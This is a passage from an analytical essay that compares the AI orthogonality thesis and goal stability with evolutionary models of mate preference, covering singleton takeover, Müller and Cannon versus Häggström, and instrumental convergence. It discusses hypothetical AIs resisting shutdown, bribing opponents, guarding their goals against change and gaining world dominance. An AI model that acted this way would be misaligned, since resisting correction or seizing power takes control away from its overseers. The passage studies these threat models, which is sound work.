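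The disadvantage might also be close to zero. Arbital points out that a paperclip maximiser can do scientific research "for now" because research will lead to more paperclips later. Similarly, females in the simulations by Henshaw and colleagues could follow an arbitrary preference with almost no added disadvantage when they were already comparing males for a useful reason. The essay replies that doing research once for the sake of paperclips is not enough, because selection also tests whether a system's motives hold up as its understanding changes. That is plausible, but the essay reports no experiment in which systems with fixed goals lost to systems that valued intelligence.

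The essay's main evidence comes from people. Evolution gave us drives for status and exploration, and we now build rockets and particle colliders. A rocket might be seen as an expensive display of status, like a peacock's tail. The essay accepts this comparison and says it shows how intelligence transforms a simple drive into something much broader. But the example supports the essay only if people came to value the exploration itself, because someone who builds rockets to gain status still has the same goal and has only changed the means.

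Selection doesn't always favour intelligence. One commenter on the essay pointed to ants, which are enormously successful because they suit their surroundings well. Small programs that copied themselves using few resources and changed quickly might outcompete a few very clever ones. The essay's author replied that ants aren't competing with us for control of the world, and that we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. That may be true of ants, but it doesn't show that the cleverest competitor generally wins.

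A more basic reply from defenders of the orthogonality thesis is that all this concerns how minds develop, not which minds are possible. Arbital describes the thesis as a statement about the space of possible designs. Even if every paperclip maximiser lost to its competitors, it would still be possible to build one.

The essay might still undermine the strong form of the thesis, which, according to Arbital, would be false if agents had special difficulty in continuing to pursue certain goals. Working out what counts as a paperclip isn't a special difficulty, because an agent working for the aliens would have to do it too. Staying devoted to paperclips might be one. But an agent devoted to human welfare would also have to preserve a complicated human concept and resist changes to its motives. If the essay is right, agents may lose good goals as well, and Christiano warned that most plausible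 failures of orthogonality would be bad news.

The mate-choice models make one part of the essay's argument more precise by relating how fast a preference erodes to how much it reduces fitness. They don't support the essay's prediction about what replaces the lost goal. When such a preference fades in Lande's model, females become less choosy, but nothing in the equations makes them more intelligent.

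### A system without rivals

A machine with a petty goal might need to win only once, because it would no longer have to compete if it gained enough power to prevent any rival from arising. AI researchers call a single dominant agent a singleton, and the essay treats this possibility as the best objection to its argument.

The equation for a preference that leaves females with fewer young helps to explain why rivals matter. Selection weakens such a preference only if females differ genetically in how choosy they are. If every female inherited exactly the same preference, they would all have fewer young, but there would be no less-choosy females to replace them, so the preference would persist. Similarly, a singleton has no rivals to replace it, so it might waste a great deal on its goal without the waste changing the goal.

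The essay answers that a singleton would still benefit from intelligence after taking over the world, because it would have to repair itself, keep control of its descendants and prepare for dangers it couldn't fully predict. But a machine can need intelligence without valuing it for its own sake.

A better reason to doubt that the goal would last is that real neural networks are untidy and may change by accident. Genetic drift likewise changes mate preferences that are free from selection. A machine might prevent such changes by comparing each copy of itself with a stored original, which a population of peafowl cannot do.

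Competition could also begin inside the machine. Christiano imagines a powerful agent made of many internal processes, some of which are better at multiplying than at serving its overall goal. The agent might have to work constantly to suppress them. The *t* haplotype spreads in mice in a similar way, even though it harms the animal that carries it.

Biology offers no close equivalent of a singleton. Even on an island without predators, peahens with different preferences would leave different numbers of young. Runaway selection also can't explain how a singleton came by its goal, because it needs a population whose members differ. It therefore adds almost nothing to the singleton objection, except the point from the equation that selection erodes a preference that lowers fitness only if there are alternatives to select.

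### Could an agent think its way out of a goal?

Although a peahen presumably never questions her preference for long trains, an intelligent machine might question a goal such as making paperclips. Müller and Cannon think this possibility undermines the usual argument that AI could end humanity. That argument combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that superintelligent AI would escape human control. They accept both claims, but say each is true of a different kind of intelligence. Escaping control would take general intelligence, which in humans includes the ability to reconsider goals. The orthogonality thesis holds only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal.

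Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary, vastly improved version of AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. According to people who worry about AI, such a program might realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. It would then be thinking about far more than the board. Müller and Cannon ask why it should never realise that some things are more important than winning at Go, when a person brought up to count grains of sand could decide to stop.

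Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that an agent needs a standard for deciding that one goal is better than another. A machine whose goal is to maximize paperclips would judge a new goal by whether adopting it would lead to more paperclips, and would nearly always reject it. There are exceptions. For example, a stronger machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promise to make 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The first machine should then agree, because changing its goal would lead to more paperclips.

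Häggström also denies that the Go program would be missing anything. It could consider the statement that killing all humans has negative utility, but the statement is false if utility means games won. A more intelligent system should be less likely to believe false statements, such as that the moon is made of green cheese.

Häggström admits that his reasoning is partly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal. His reasoning would fail if moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and an agent that discovers them has to act on them. He is sceptical that all three conditions hold but doesn't rule it out. Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, also defends the thesis mainly by answering objections. He adds some tentative reasons to think the thesis would hold for a superintelligence made by methods close to today's,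 especially reinforcement learning.

Another criticism concerns the idea that rational agents protect their goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) argues that abandoning a goal doesn't make an agent fail to take the necessary means to any goal it has. For example, an agent that has stopped wanting paperclips has no reason to make them. An obvious reply is that the agent decides before the change, while it still wants paperclips and can foresee that abandoning the goal will lead to fewer of them. Even if the criticism succeeds, it only removes a reason to expect goals to stay the same, and doesn't show what they would change into.

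Häggström's argument works best for a machine with a single, clear goal. People have many goals and can judge one by another, as when someone gives up smoking to see their grandchildren grow up. Trained language models also have many loosely connected preferences. If a future system did too, Müller and Cannon could be right that it would revise some of them. But it would judge them by its other preferences, which might be just as accidental.

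An agent might learn that its preferences came from runaway selection. Suppose a peahen learned that her preference for long trains had spread only because other females shared it. She could no longer defend it as a guide to good mates. The debunking arguments that Dale and Saad discuss would give her a reason to doubt any belief that long trains are objectively better, but not a reason to stop liking them. Similarly, people who learn why they crave sugar generally go on enjoying it.

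A machine able to conquer the world could notice that its goal was an accident of training and not mind. The essay says it is hard to believe that such a machine wouldn't notice, but noticing would matter only if the machine already cared where its goals came from. A history of runaway selection would make a preference harder to justify, but it doesn't let us predict whether an agent would give the preference up.

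Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, proposes treating an agent's changing goals as a path through the space of possible goals and asking where the path could end. The orthogonality thesis suggests that it could end almost anywhere, whereas a compelling moral truth would leave only one end point. There could also be a moderate number of end points, or none. Each possibility has a rough counterpart in the evolution of preferences.

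| Where an agent's goals could settle | Counterpart in evolution |
|---|---|
| Almost anywhere | Choosing costs nothing, so every strength of preference has an ornament that balances it |
| In one place | Choosing has a small cost, so the preference fades to nothing |
| In a few separate places | Green and blue beards, where whichever is common defeats newcomers |
| Nowhere | Preferences and ornaments that cycle without end |

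The resemblance is only mathematical, since these populations change by selection rather than reflection. But it suggests that a weak pressure on an agent's goals, like the small fitness loss from being choosy about mates, could have a large effect yet be very hard to detect.

Häggström says that if there are a few separate end points, developers need to find out which ones lead to good outcomes and start the system close enough to one of those to be drawn towards it. That strategy would not work for a system whose goals drifted like the preferences of a population on Lande's line.
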